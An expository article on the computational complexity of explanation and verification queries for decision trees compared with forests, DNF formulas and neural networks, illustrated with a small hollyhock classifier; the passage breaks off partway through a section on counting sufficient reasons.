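# Which Questions About a Decision Tree Can Be Answered in Polynomial Time, and How the Same Questions Fare on Forests and Neural Networks

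## Decision trees, queries, and what counts as an efficient answer

A decision tree classifies a case by a sequence of tests. Each test checks one feature and sends the case down one of two branches, until the case reaches a leaf, which gives its class. Decision trees are generally considered interpretable, unlike random forests and neural networks. A person can follow every route through a tree of ten nodes by eye, but it is less clear in what sense a tree of fifty thousand nodes is interpretable.

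One way to make it precise is to consider computation rather than human readers. An applicant whom a bank turns down may want to know which facts in the application were enough for the refusal, or what smallest change would have reversed it. A regulator may want to know whether the classifier ever relies on a feature that should play no role. The classifier determines the exact answers to these questions, but the time a computer needs to find them depends on the type of classifier. For decision trees, fast procedures exist for many of these questions. For forests and neural networks, no known procedure is fast in every case, and there are good reasons to doubt that one exists.

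### Classifiers, instances and trees

The theory is about Boolean classifiers, which map n features, each 0 or 1, to class 1 (positive) or class 0 (negative). An instance assigns a value to every feature, so there are 2^n instances. A partial instance fixes some features and leaves the others open, and its completions are the instances that agree with it on the fixed features. With four features, the partial instance x1 = 1, x2 = 0 has four completions, one for each setting of x3 and x4.

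Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, use a toy classifier that separates common hollyhocks from other plants, and it will serve as the example throughout. Its features are deciduous foliage (x1), heart-shaped leaves (x2), large flowers (x3) and a light green stem (x4). The classifier is the function

f = x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4)).

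A plant counts as a common hollyhock if it has deciduous foliage and either heart-shaped leaves or both large flowers and a light green stem. Five of the 16 instances are positive: the four with x1 = x2 = 1, and (1,0,1,1).

A Boolean decision tree has a feature at each internal node and a class at each leaf. One tree for f tests the four features in turn:

```
x1
├─ 0: class 0
└─ 1: x2
      ├─ 1: class 1
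      └─ 0: x3
            ├─ 0: class 0
            └─ 1: x4
                  ├─ 0: class 0
                  └─ 1: class 1
```

The size of a tree is its number of nodes, here nine (four tests and five leaves). Its depth is the number of tests on the longest path from the root to a leaf, here four. No path tests the same feature twice. This is a standard assumption for all trees in the literature, and it loses no generality because the outcome of a repeated test is already known, so the test can be removed.

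Audemard and colleagues draw another tree for f that starts with x2, has to test x1 on both sides, and has eleven nodes. They also write f as a list of rules: if x1 and x2, then class 1; otherwise, if not x1, then class 0; otherwise, if x3 and x4, then class 1; otherwise class 0. All of these representations compute the same function, so a question about the function has the same answer whichever one a program receives, but the time the program needs can differ enormously. The results in this field are therefore about representations and don't show which functions are simple.

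Real trees usually test numbers as well as yes/no features. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) discusses a tree over age and body-mass index whose thresholds cut age into three intervals and the index into four. Two people in the same intervals always reach the same leaf, so the intervals can replace the numbers. But if each interval becomes a Boolean feature, exactly one of the features for each number must be 1, so many of the 2^n assignments are impossible. *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) points out that minimal explanations over such features can miss the intended ones. The Boolean setting therefore simplifies the problem, though only mildly for trees.

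### Queries as properties of a model family

A query is a precise question about a classifier, and sometimes about an instance too, that has an exact answer. A family of models, such as decision trees, supports a query if one algorithm answers it correctly for every model in the family in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The query is then tractable for that family. Audemard and colleagues define the computational intelligibility of a family as "the set of tractable XAI queries supported by the family", where XAI stands for explainable AI.

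Efficiency should be measured against the size of the model because a slow method is always available, which is to list all 2^n instances in a table, classify each one, and read off the answer. The table has 16 lines for the hollyhock classifier but about 10^30 for a classifier with 100 features, even though a tree over those features may have only a few hundred nodes. A query is tractable if a program can answer it from those few hundred nodes without building the table.

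This way of thinking predates the current interest in explanation. It comes from knowledge compilation, the practice of translating a logical formula once, possibly with a great deal of computation, into a form that allows many later questions to be answered quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen such forms by how compactly they express a formula and which of eight queries they support. These queries include whether any assignment satisfies the formula, whether every assignment does, and how many do. Where a form does not support a query, the paper's table usually marks it as "does not satisfy unless P = NP", a condition explained below.

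Darwiche and Marquis's map already covers close relatives of decision trees, the free binary decision diagrams. As in a tree, no path in such a diagram tests a variable twice, but branches may merge. These diagrams support six of the eight queries. Testing whether one diagram entails another is intractable unless P = NP, and Darwiche and Marquis left open whether equivalence can be tested in polynomial time. Decision trees are the diagrams whose branches never merge, and they support all eight queries.

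Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) brought the method to machine learning in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They compiled Bayesian network classifiers, which compute a probability and compare it with a threshold, into decision diagrams and worked out explanations on the diagrams. One classifier, which predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, compiled into a diagram of 630 nodes. For one Republican who had voted yes seven times, three of those yes votes were enough to keep the prediction if the other four became no votes and the original no votes stayed the same. Guaranteeing the prediction regardless of the remaining votes required fixing at least nine votes, some of them no votes.

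The two numbers belong to different notions of explanation, both of which Shih and colleagues introduced for classifiers. A minimum-cardinality explanation of a positive instance is obtained by turning as many of its ones into zeros as possible while keeping it positive. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in the instance guarantee its class, whatever values the other features take. If no feature can be removed from the set, the sufficient reason is subset-minimal, and Shih and colleagues call it a prime-implicant explanation. Finding minimum-cardinality explanations takes little computation once the classifier has been compiled into a diagram. The compilation itself is hard, and they prove it NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, the simplest kind they consider.

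*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses queries to rank families of models. It defines a family A as strictly more interpretable than a family B with respect to a query Q if Q on A lies in a complexity class K1, Q on B is hard for a complexity class K2, and K1 is strictly smaller than K2. Under standard assumptions, decision trees are strictly more interpretable than multilayer neural networks on all three queries used for the ranking. A perceptron compares a single weighted sum with a threshold, and the order of trees and perceptrons changes with the query. Counting the positive completions of a partial instance is easy on trees and hard on perceptrons, while finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard on trees and easy on perceptrons. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of queries, as Barceló and colleagues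 acknowledge. They also do not claim that their notion is the right account of interpretability, since most accounts refer to human readers.

In the same year, Audemard and colleagues drew up a longer list of queries and asked which operations a representation must support for each query to be tractable. For example, counting the instances of a class is tractable on any representation in which one can quickly fix variables and count satisfying assignments. The 2021 paper studied nine of these queries on seven families of classifiers.

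### The nine queries and the gap between families

Explanation queries concern a classifier's decision on one given instance, while verification queries concern its behaviour as a whole. A counterfactual (third line of the table) is an instance of the other class that differs from the given one in as few features as possible.

| Query | Kind | Answer for the hollyhock classifier |
|---|---|---|
| List the minimum-cardinality explanations of an instance | Explanation | For (1,1,1,1), only (1,1,0,0) |
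| Find one subset-minimal sufficient reason for an instance | Explanation | For (1,1,1,1), x1 and x2 |
| List the counterfactuals of an instance | Explanation | For (1,1,1,1), only (0,1,1,1) |
| Count the instances of a class | Verification | 5 positive, 11 negative |
| List the instances of a class | Verification | The five positive instances given above |
| Decide whether a feature value is mandatory or forbidden in a class | Verification | x1 = 1 is mandatory in class 1 |
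| Decide whether a feature is irrelevant to a class | Verification | No feature is irrelevant to class 1 |
| Decide whether raising (or lowering) a feature can ever take an instance out of a class | Verification | Raising a feature never takes an instance out of class 1 |
| Measure the distance from a prototype to the farthest member of its class | Verification | From (1,1,1,1), 2 |

The last query does take an instance as input, but the instance is a prototype the user has in mind for the class. A large distance may be a sign that something went wrong in training.

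Papers define the first query differently. For a negative instance, Shih and colleagues (2018) turn zeros into ones and keep as few zeros as possible, while Audemard and colleagues minimise the ones for both classes. On the hollyhock classifier, Audemard and colleagues' convention gives (0,0,0,0) as the explanation of every negative instance, which is correct but not very helpful. Under the 2018 convention, the plant (0,1,1,1) is its own explanation, which correctly attributes its negative classification to its foliage.

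Audemard and colleagues prove that all nine queries are tractable for decision trees. For the other six families they prove that none of the nine is tractable unless P = NP. Those families are:

- formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join several "and" conditions by "or";
- decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules like the list for f above;
- random forests, in which trees vote and the majority wins;
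- boosted trees, in which the votes carry weights;
- Boolean multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks built from threshold units;
- binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are mostly −1 or 1.

For the three queries that call for a list, finding even a single entry is already hard.

Each of the seven families can represent every Boolean function, so the gap does not come from differences in what they can express. Ordinary readability does not explain it either. The DNF formula (x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3 and x4) represents the hollyhock concept, and most people would find it at least as easy to read as the tree, yet DNF formulas score zero out of nine. Computational intelligibility measures what a program can extract from a model, and a type of model that is easy to read in small cases can still be hard for a program to analyze in large ones.

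All nine queries can be answered in polynomial time on decision trees also partly because of which queries are on the list. It leaves out the smallest sufficient reason, a query that Barceló and colleagues studied, which is NP-hard to find for decision trees too.

### What the complexity classes mean

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a given set of feature values determines the class that a given decision tree predicts. P is a generous standard of efficiency, since it allows a running time of n^20, but the procedures for trees in the following sections are much faster than that.

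NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that one can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a given formula true. In the usual form for SAT, the hollyhock concept is x1 and (x2 or x3) and (x2 or x4). The assignment (1,1,0,0) certifies that this formula is satisfiable. Checking a certificate is quick, but finding one for a large formula can be much harder. *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) describes the P versus NP question as whether every problem with efficiently verifiable solutions also has efficiently computable ones. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial algorithm for it would give one for SAT, and therefore for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Several of the nine queries return a number, an instance or a list instead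 of a yes or no, but hardness still means that a polynomial algorithm for one of these would make P equal to NP.

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a short certificate. One example is the problem of deciding whether the values of three given features suffice to determine a neural network's decision. A single completion that changes the decision shows that they don't, but confirming that they do seems to require checking all completions. Barceló and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons.

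The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. It contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could also solve any NP problem in a single step. Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features is complete for this class. An algorithm can guess the features, but checking the guess is the coNP problem just described.

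#P is the counting counterpart of NP. Its standard example is the number of satisfying assignments of a formula, which for the hollyhock formula is five. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since anyone who has the number can see whether it is zero. It can also be much harder. For a perceptron it is trivial to tell whether a partial instance has a positive completion, because one can set each open feature to whichever value raises the weighted sum. Counting the positive completions is #P-complete.

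Queries that require a list of answers need a separate standard of efficiency, because the list may be too long to write out in polynomial time. For example, a tree over 100 features with a single test has three nodes but 2^99 positive instances. The usual requirement is polynomial delay. In the version that Audemard and colleagues adopted in 2020, the algorithm outputs every answer exactly once, and the wait between consecutive answers, or between the last answer and the signal that the list is complete, is polynomial in the size of the representation. Darwiche and Marquis had required only that the total time be polynomial in the size of the formula and the number of answers, which allows a very long wait before the first answer. With polynomial delay, a user who wants ten positive instances of the three-node tree can get them quickly and stop.

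### Worst cases and unproved assumptions

A tractability result for trees holds for every tree and depends on no unproven assumption. Hardness results are weaker on both counts. If a query on random forests is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer it for every forest unless P = NP, but how long it takes on a trained forest remains open. The hardness proofs use forests built to encode difficult formulas, and trained forests need not resemble them. Barceló and colleagues name the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their framework, and Audemard and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out how hard their queries are in practice.

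Hardness results also depend on conjectures, and one of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted by OpenAI in October 2026 with a proof checked by computer in Lean. The hypothesis, as Cook (2026) summarises it in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, held that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the statement that the Lean proof establishes and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, for a weaker but still subexponential bound. Every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis now rests on a false assumption. The refutation has no practical effect for now because, by Szeider's calculation, the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. NP-hardness results rest on the weaker assumption that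 P and NP differ. A SAT algorithm that takes less than exponential time but more than any polynomial does not contradict that assumption, so the gap between trees and the other six families remains.

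## Restricting a tree and counting its instances

The fast procedures for decision trees rely on two properties of their paths. First, each instance reaches exactly one leaf, because it has one value for each feature and so can take only one branch at each test. Second, every leaf receives at least one instance, because no path tests a feature twice and so the conditions along a path never contradict each other.

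### Why the paths matter

The five leaves of the hollyhock tree divide the 16 instances among themselves:

| Conditions on the path | Class | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 8 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1 | 4 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

A path with k tests fixes k features and leaves n − k open, so its leaf receives 2^(n−k) instances.

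Joining the positive paths by "or" gives a DNF formula, here (x1 and x2) or (x1 and not x2 and x3 and x4). *Knowledge Compilation for Model Counting* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2013) describes a decision tree as a deterministic DNF formula, which means that no instance satisfies two of its terms. The shorter formula for the same concept, (x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3 and x4), is not deterministic because (1,1,1,1) satisfies both terms. Adding the terms' counts, four and two, therefore gives six instances instead of the correct five.

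Subtracting the overlap is easy with two terms, but with many terms any group of them may overlap, and the number of groups grows exponentially. Counting the satisfying assignments of a DNF formula exactly is #P-complete, as *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains, but a method by Karp and Luby estimates the number by sampling. It picks a term with probability proportional to its size, then picks a random instance that satisfies the term and checks whether an earlier term also covers it. The estimate is the share of draws that no earlier term covers, multiplied by the sum of the term sizes. For the hollyhock formula, the term sizes sum to six and the share tends to 5/6, so the estimate tends to five.

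Disjointness appears to be necessary for fast exact counting, since every form in Darwiche and Marquis's map that supports counting has it. But it is not sufficient, because binary decision diagrams whose paths may test a variable repeatedly also send each instance to a single leaf, yet support none of the eight queries unless P = NP.

The reason is that such diagrams can encode satisfiability (SAT). Any formula that joins "or" clauses by "and" converts quickly into a diagram by building a small diagram for each clause and replacing the positive leaf of each one with the root of the next. Some path always leads to the last positive leaf, but it may require x1 = 1 in one clause and x1 = 0 in another. Finding a path without such a contradiction amounts to solving SAT.

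Decision trees avoid this problem because only one route leads to each node. A program can therefore remove repeated tests as it moves down the tree, which Koriche and colleagues note takes linear time. A node where branches merge may receive some instances with x1 = 0 and others with x1 = 1, so a second test of x1 may be needed below it.

### Restriction

Restriction shows how a tree behaves once some features have known values. Given a partial instance, the procedure is:

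1. At each node that tests a fixed feature, delete the branch for the other value.
2. Delete everything that the root no longer reaches.
3. Replace each node that has only one branch left with the node below it.

Fixing x3 = 1 (large flowers) in the hollyhock tree removes the test of x3 and the leaf for small flowers, so seven of the nine nodes remain:

```
x1
├─ 0: class 0
└─ 1: x2
      ├─ 1: class 1
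      └─ 0: x4
            ├─ 0: class 0
            └─ 1: class 1
```

The procedure handles each node once, so its running time is linear in the size of the tree and the number of features. The result is another decision tree, no larger than the original.

A class is still possible after restriction exactly when a leaf of that class remains. If one does, we can complete the instance to that class by setting the open features on the leaf's path as the path requires and the other open features arbitrarily. For example, fixing x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 leaves only negative leaves, so the tree never classifies a plant with neither heart-shaped leaves nor large flowers as a hollyhock. Searching for a leaf of a given class also takes linear time. Barceló and colleagues use this search to check whether a given set of feature values forces a class.

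Restriction is easy for other representations too. Darwiche and Marquis, who call it conditioning, show that every representation in their map supports it in polynomial time. To restrict a formula, a program substitutes the known values. But deciding whether the resulting formula has a satisfying assignment can be as hard as SAT, while in a tree the program only has to look for a positive leaf.

### Counting the instances of a class

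To count the positive instances, give each positive leaf the value 1 and each negative leaf the value 0. Then work upwards and give each inner node the mean of its two children's values. The value of the root, multiplied by 2^n, is the number of positive instances. For the hollyhock tree:

- x4 gets the mean of 0 and 1, which is 1/2;
- x3 gets the mean of 0 and 1/2, which is 1/4;
- x2 gets the mean of 1 and 1/4, which is 5/8;
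- x1 gets the mean of 0 and 5/8, which is 5/16.

With four features there are 16 instances, so 5 are positive and the other 11 are negative.

The value of a node is the share of positive instances among those that reach it. This equals the mean of its children's values because the instances that reach a node split evenly between its branches. The even split depends on the rule against repeated tests, because if an earlier test had already fixed the feature, all the instances would take the same branch.

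The procedure does one addition and one halving per inner node, so the number of arithmetic operations is linear in the size of the tree. Each number has at most about n binary digits, so the total time is at most proportional to the size of the tree times n.

Adding the instances at the positive leaves, 4 + 1, gives the same answer just as quickly. But counting node by node also works for the free binary decision diagrams that Barceló and colleagues study. Merging branches can give these diagrams exponentially more paths than nodes, so counting path by path can be impractical.

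To count the positive completions of a partial instance (the count-completions query), we restrict the tree and then apply the same procedure, multiplying the value of the root by 2 to the power of the number of open features. With x3 = 1, the tests of x4, x2 and x1 (the root) have values 1/2, 3/4 and 3/8. Three features are open, so 3 of the 8 completions are positive. With x3 = 0, the root has value 1/4, so 2 of the 8 completions are positive. The two counts add up to the 5 found before.

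Barceló and colleagues illustrate the use of such counts with an imaginary journal that uses a machine to accept or reject papers. A rejected author learns that the system accepts only 1 in 20 papers that do not cite the journal. From this, the author can see how much the missing citation matters, even though it does not guarantee rejection.

Audemard and colleagues define the frequency of a feature in a class as the share of the class's members that have the feature. This differs from the share of instances with the feature that belong to the class. Large flowers have a frequency of 3/5 among the positive instances, but only 3/8 of the instances with large flowers are positive.

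### Listing the instances of a class

Since the leaves describe disjoint sets, a program can list the instances of a class leaf by leaf without repeating any. At each of the class's leaves, it keeps the values on the path fixed and counts in binary through all settings of the other features. For the hollyhock tree, it first lists (1,1,0,0), (1,1,0,1), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1) from the leaf under x2 = 1, and then (1,0,1,1) from the leaf under x4 = 1.

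Between two answers, the program at worst walks through the rest of the tree to the next suitable leaf and writes down n values. The delay is therefore at most linear in the size of the tree and the number of features, however many instances the class has. The same bound holds for the time between the last answer and the end of the procedure.

Darwiche and Marquis describe a more general method for listing positive instances, which works for any representation that supports restriction and a test for whether a positive instance exists. The method fixes the features one at a time and drops any choice that leaves no positive completion. Their version extends all partial instances in parallel, so the first complete instance appears only near the end. Completing one partial instance before starting on the next gives polynomial delay.

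This method also lists the positive instances of a DNF formula without repetition, although counting them is hard. A negative instance must falsify every term, so finding even one is as hard as SAT. In a tree, however, each class has its own leaves, and Audemard and colleagues point out that swapping the leaf labels turns any procedure for one class into a procedure for the other.

### What a count can reveal about a trained tree

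Audemard and colleagues note that a count very different from what a user expects may point to a problem with the training data. In *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (2019), Usman, Wang and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They trained decision trees to recognise properties of relations, such as whether a relation on six elements is a partial order. Each of the 36 ordered pairs of elements was one yes/no feature, so there were 2^36 possible inputs, about 69 billion. Half the examples in the data were positive and half negative, and they used a tenth of the data for training and the rest for testing.

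On the test data, 99.4% of the relations that the tree classified as partial orders were partial orders. Over the whole input space, excluding many duplicates that differ only in the names of the elements, only 0.59% were. The tree missed almost no partial orders, so its positive class was about 170 times too large. Anyone who knew roughly how many partial orders exist could have found this error from the size of that class alone.

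Much of the gap comes from a difference in class balance. The reported figures imply that only about one input in 5,000 is a partial order, whereas half of the test examples were. The tree wrongly accepted about 0.6% of the negative test examples. When half of the examples are positive, this error rate barely lowers the share of accepted inputs that are partial orders, but when only one in 5,000 is positive, it alone would lower that share to about 3%.

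Usman and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data for another property, antisymmetry. Over the whole space, 19% of positive classifications were correct when 99 of every 100 training examples were positive, 46% when half were, and 97% when one in 100 was, a balance close to the true ratio. On test data, the share of correct positive classifications never fell below 97%.

These comparisons needed general-purpose counting programs because they combine the tree with a logical formula for the true property. Counting the inputs on which two trees disagree is much easier. For each leaf of one tree, an algorithm can restrict the other tree to the conditions on the leaf's path and count the instances that the restricted tree assigns to the class opposite the leaf's. This takes at most about as many operations as the product of the two trees' sizes, apart from the extra work of handling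 long numbers.

A low rate of disagreement can be misleading if one class is rare. Usman and colleagues trained two trees with different settings to recognise total orders. The trees disagreed on only 0.1% of all inputs, but each rejected half of the inputs that the other accepted.

### When uniform counts mislead

An exact count gives every combination of feature values the same weight, but real cases are rarely spread so evenly. A bank's tree could approve 90% of all instances and still refuse nearly every real applicant. A leaf two tests below the root holds a quarter of all instances even if no real case reaches it, while a leaf 20 tests down holds about one in a million and may still receive most of the data. When several yes/no features stand for intervals of one number, such as age, the count also includes many combinations that cannot occur.

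For the same reason, the 0.59% figure for partial orders does not predict how the tree would perform in use. If a program produced mostly partial orders, most of the tree's positive classifications would be correct.

If the features are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1, the counting procedure takes a weighted mean of the children's values at each node instead of a plain one. Darwiche and Marquis note that for the forms in their map, computing a probability under independence is tractable whenever counting is. Suppose 90% of plants have deciduous foliage, 10% heart-shaped leaves, 50% large flowers and 20% a light green stem. The values from x4 up to x1 are then 0.2, 0.1, 0.19 and 0.171, so about 17% of plants count as hollyhocks, compared with 31% under uniform weights.

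If the features depend on each other, the probability of a class is still the sum of the probabilities of its leaves, but computing it requires a model of the data that can quickly give the probability of each path. A simpler option is to run a sample of real cases through the tree and count how many reach each leaf. This estimates how common a class is in practice, but it leaves out combinations of feature values missing from the sample, which an exact count includes. The choice of distribution also affects Shapley values, which divide a decision among the features.

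## Finding features that suffice for a decision

We can easily check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a tree's decision by restricting the tree. We fix those features to their values in the instance, and the set is sufficient exactly when every remaining leaf has the instance's class.

The set of all n features always passes this test, but it only repeats the instance. The task is therefore to find a subset-minimal sufficient reason, which is a set that passes the test but would fail it if any feature were dropped.

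### Deleting features one at a time

The standard procedure shrinks the full set step by step. In the form that Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) give in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, it works as follows:

1. Start with all features.
2. Take one feature out of the set and restrict the tree to the instance's values on the rest.
3. If only leaves of the instance's class remain, leave the feature out. Otherwise put it back.
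4. Repeat with the next feature until every feature has had its turn.

For the plant (1,1,1,1), which the hollyhock tree classifies as positive, trying the features in the order x3, x4, x2, x1 gives:

| Feature tried | Features still fixed | Classes of the remaining leaves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1, x2, x4 | 1 | x3 stays out |
| x4 | x1, x2 | 1 | x4 stays out |
| x2 | x1 | 0 and 1 | x2 goes back in |
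| x1 | x2 | 0 and 1 | x1 goes back in |

The result is {x1, x2}: deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves are enough to make the plant a hollyhock.

One pass is enough because removing features from a set only adds completions. If the set doesn't suffice without x2, no smaller set without x2 does either, so x2 need not be tried again. The procedure therefore makes at most n checks, each taking time linear in the size of the tree. For a tree with a thousand nodes and 100 features, that is on the order of 100,000 steps.

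The order of the deletions can change the result. If we try x2 first, x1, x3 and x4 stay fixed and both remaining leaves are positive, so we can delete x2. None of the other three can then be deleted, which leaves {x1, x3, x4}. This reason is subset-minimal, although {x1, x2} is smaller. Finding a smallest reason is NP-hard, but deletion often comes close. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) compared the reasons found by deletion with the smallest reasons on trained trees, and reported 12 data sets in detail. The median sizes were equal on 11 of them. On the other, the median was 14 for deletion and 13 for the smallest reasons.

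### What a sufficient reason has to rule out

The leaves of the other class show why a set of features suffices. The tree has three negative leaves. For each one, we collect the features on its path for which the plant (1,1,1,1) has the opposite value:

| Path to the negative leaf | Features on which (1,1,1,1) disagrees |
|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | x1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | x2, x3 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | x2, x4 |

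Fixing any one feature in a collection means that no completion can reach the leaf. If all the features in the collection are open, changing exactly those features sends the plant to that leaf. So a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from every collection. Such a set is called a hitting set.

In the example, every hitting set must contain x1. It must also contain either x2, which meets both of the other collections, or x3 and x4 together. The only subset-minimal sufficient reasons for this plant are therefore {x1, x2} and {x1, x3, x4}. A single run of the deletion procedure could not have shown that there are no others.

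### Why the path is a poor explanation

People usually explain a tree's decision by listing the tests on the path. These tests always suffice, since every instance with the same values on them reaches the same leaf, but some are often unnecessary. For the plant (1,0,1,1), the path tests all four features. The collections for the three negative leaves are {x1}, {x3} and {x4}, so these three features suffice and x2 is redundant. Including x2 is also misleading, because it presents the lack of heart-shaped leaves as a reason for calling the plant a hollyhock, when such leaves actually count in favour of a hollyhock.

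Paths also depend on the order in which the learning algorithm placed the tests. The eleven-node tree for the same function starts with x2, so its path for (0,1,1,1) tests x2 and x1, while the path in the nine-node tree tests only x1. Sufficient reasons depend only on the function, so the only subset-minimal one for this input is {x1} in both trees.

Even in a tree with only two tests, a path can include a redundant test. Suppose a tree on binary features a and b returns class 0 if a = 0, and otherwise tests b, returning class 0 if b = 0 and class 1 if b = 1. The path for a = 1 and b = 0 tests both features, but b = 0 alone guarantees class 0, because the tree also returns class 0 when a = 0.

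Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path can contain arbitrarily many redundant tests, even in the smallest possible tree. Their example is the function that is positive when at least one of m features is 1. Its only negative instance has all zeros, so the path to a negative leaf must test all m features. The last test's other branch, for the value 1, must end in a positive leaf because no features are left to test. The path to that leaf has m tests, but its last feature alone is a sufficient reason. With 20 features, the path is 20 times as long as the reason, whatever the order of the tests.

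Izza and colleagues also characterise the trees without redundancy as those in which every path is a subset-minimal reason for its class. They argue that such trees are very unlikely in practice. These trees can also be hard to read. For example, a tree that determines whether the number of ones among n binary features is even has no redundant tests, since changing any feature changes the class, but every path tests all n features and the tree has 2^n leaves.

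### Three ways to shorten a path

To remove the redundancy, we can run the deletion procedure on the features of the path alone, with all the others open from the start. The result holds for every instance that reaches the same leaf, but this version of the procedure can miss reasons that include features off the path. For (1,1,1,1), the path tests only x1 and x2, so this version cannot find {x1, x3, x4}.

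Izza and colleagues give three polynomial-time algorithms for this task. One lists the collections for all leaves of the other class, then deletes features as long as the remaining features include at least one from every collection. However, writing out all the paths can take space quadratic in the number of nodes.

The tree-traversal algorithm does not need the list. After deleting each feature, it walks down the tree from the root, following both branches at open features and only the matching branch at fixed ones. If it reaches a leaf of another class, it puts the feature back. This is the same deletion procedure, with the restriction done during the walk.

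The remaining algorithm translates the problem into Horn clauses, a restricted kind of logical formula whose consistency a program can check in linear time. There is one variable for each feature, which is true if the feature is open, and one for each node, which we can read as "some completion reaches this node". For an instance, the clauses then amount to four rules:

- Some completion reaches the root.
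- If some completion reaches a node, then some completion reaches the child on the instance's own branch.
- If some completion reaches a node whose feature is open, then some completion reaches the other child too.
- No completion reaches a leaf of the other class.

A solver then opens features until opening another would break a rule. For (1,1,1,1), the rules imply that x1 must stay fixed, and that x3 and x4 must too if x2 is open. The solver can therefore open either x2 alone or both x3 and x4, which gives the same two sufficient reasons as before.

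According to Izza and colleagues, an advantage of this encoding is that one can add rules that exclude impossible inputs, such as "age over 60 implies age over 40", as long as these rules are also Horn clauses. Such rules matter when several yes/no features stand for ranges of one number.

Numeric features present another problem, because a sufficient reason fixes a feature to its exact value in the instance. In a decision tree, the conditions on a path can solve this because they are already ranges. For classifiers in general, *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) describes how to widen each exact value as far as the decision allows. An explanation can then give a height between 1.75 and 1.84 metres instead of exactly 1.825.

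### How much redundancy real trees contain

The hollyhock tree is a small example of the path redundancy that Izza and colleagues measured in their 2022 study. Three of its five paths are redundant: the one for (1,0,1,1) and the two that lead to negative leaves below x2. For instance, the path x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 has four tests, but x2 = 0 and x4 = 0 suffice. Four of the 16 instances take one of the redundant paths.

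Izza and colleagues used 67 public data sets and two programs for learning trees. The first, Interpretable AI (IAI), is designed to produce readable trees, and the researchers limited their depth to 6. They ran the second, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), with pruning, which removes branches that contribute little.

| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of all possible inputs that take a redundant path, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
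| Highest such share for any data set | 89% | 98% |
| Average time to train a tree | 70 s | 0.1 s |
| Average time to remove the redundancy from a tree | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

Individual trees differ a lot from the averages. In the IAI tree for a data set on cars, 19 of the 22 paths were redundant, and on average 45% of the features on those paths were unnecessary. In the tree for a data set of handwritten digits, none of the 61 paths was redundant. This is probably partly because that tree distinguishes ten classes, so more leaves belong to other classes and a sufficient reason has to rule them all out. The shares of inputs count every possible input equally, so they do not measure how many real cases take a redundant path.

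Izza and colleagues call the time for removing redundancy negligible. With ITI, it was longer on average than the training time, but still under a third of a second for a whole tree on a laptop. The Horn encoding was faster than tree traversal on about two thirds of the trees.

The difference between paths and reasons was larger on data sets that require deep trees. In one ITI tree with 9,969 nodes and a depth of 60, a path of length 42 had reasons of between 10 and 14 features. However, the path lengths seem to count repeated tests of the same feature, because the study gives paths of length 16 for the Adult census data, which have only 14 features. Some of the shortening on deep trees therefore comes from merging repeated tests.

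Redundancy is also common in trees that people chose as good examples. Izza and colleagues examined 24 trees from textbooks and articles, and every one had at least one redundant path. In published trees from two programs that search for optimal sparse trees, which balance accuracy against size, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One tree, for judging positions in tic-tac-toe, has a path that tests five squares, although an x in each of the two right-hand corners suffices for the decision.

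Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means that their paths are succinct explanations. This conclusion is fair for someone who has only a drawing of the tree. They warn, for example, that an unnecessary condition may distract a physician from the symptoms crucial for a diagnosis.

A program can remove the redundancy from a path in polynomial time. Izza and colleagues agree, and argue that trees can be called interpretable because rigorous explanations can be computed efficiently. Their results therefore count against reading explanations off the paths, but support the view that trees are computationally intelligible. Redundancy matters much more when people have to read the tree themselves than when software presents the explanation.

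### How many sufficient reasons one decision can have

An instance follows only one path through the tree, but it can have an enormous number of subset-minimal sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues show this with a tree that tests features in pairs. If the first feature of a pair is 1, the tree moves on to the next pair. If it is 0, the tree returns the second feature's value as the class. After the last pair, the tree returns the value of one final feature.

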